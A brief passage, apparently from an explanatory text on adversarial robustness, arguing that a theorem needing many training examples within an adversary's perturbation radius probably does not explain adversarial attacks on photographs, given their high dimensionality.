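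The theorem probably doesn't explain attacks on photographs. It requires many training examples within the distance an adversary can move the input. With r = 0.1 in ten dimensions, n would have to be far above 10 billion. Photographs have thousands of dimensions, and a change too small to see rarely reaches even one other training image.
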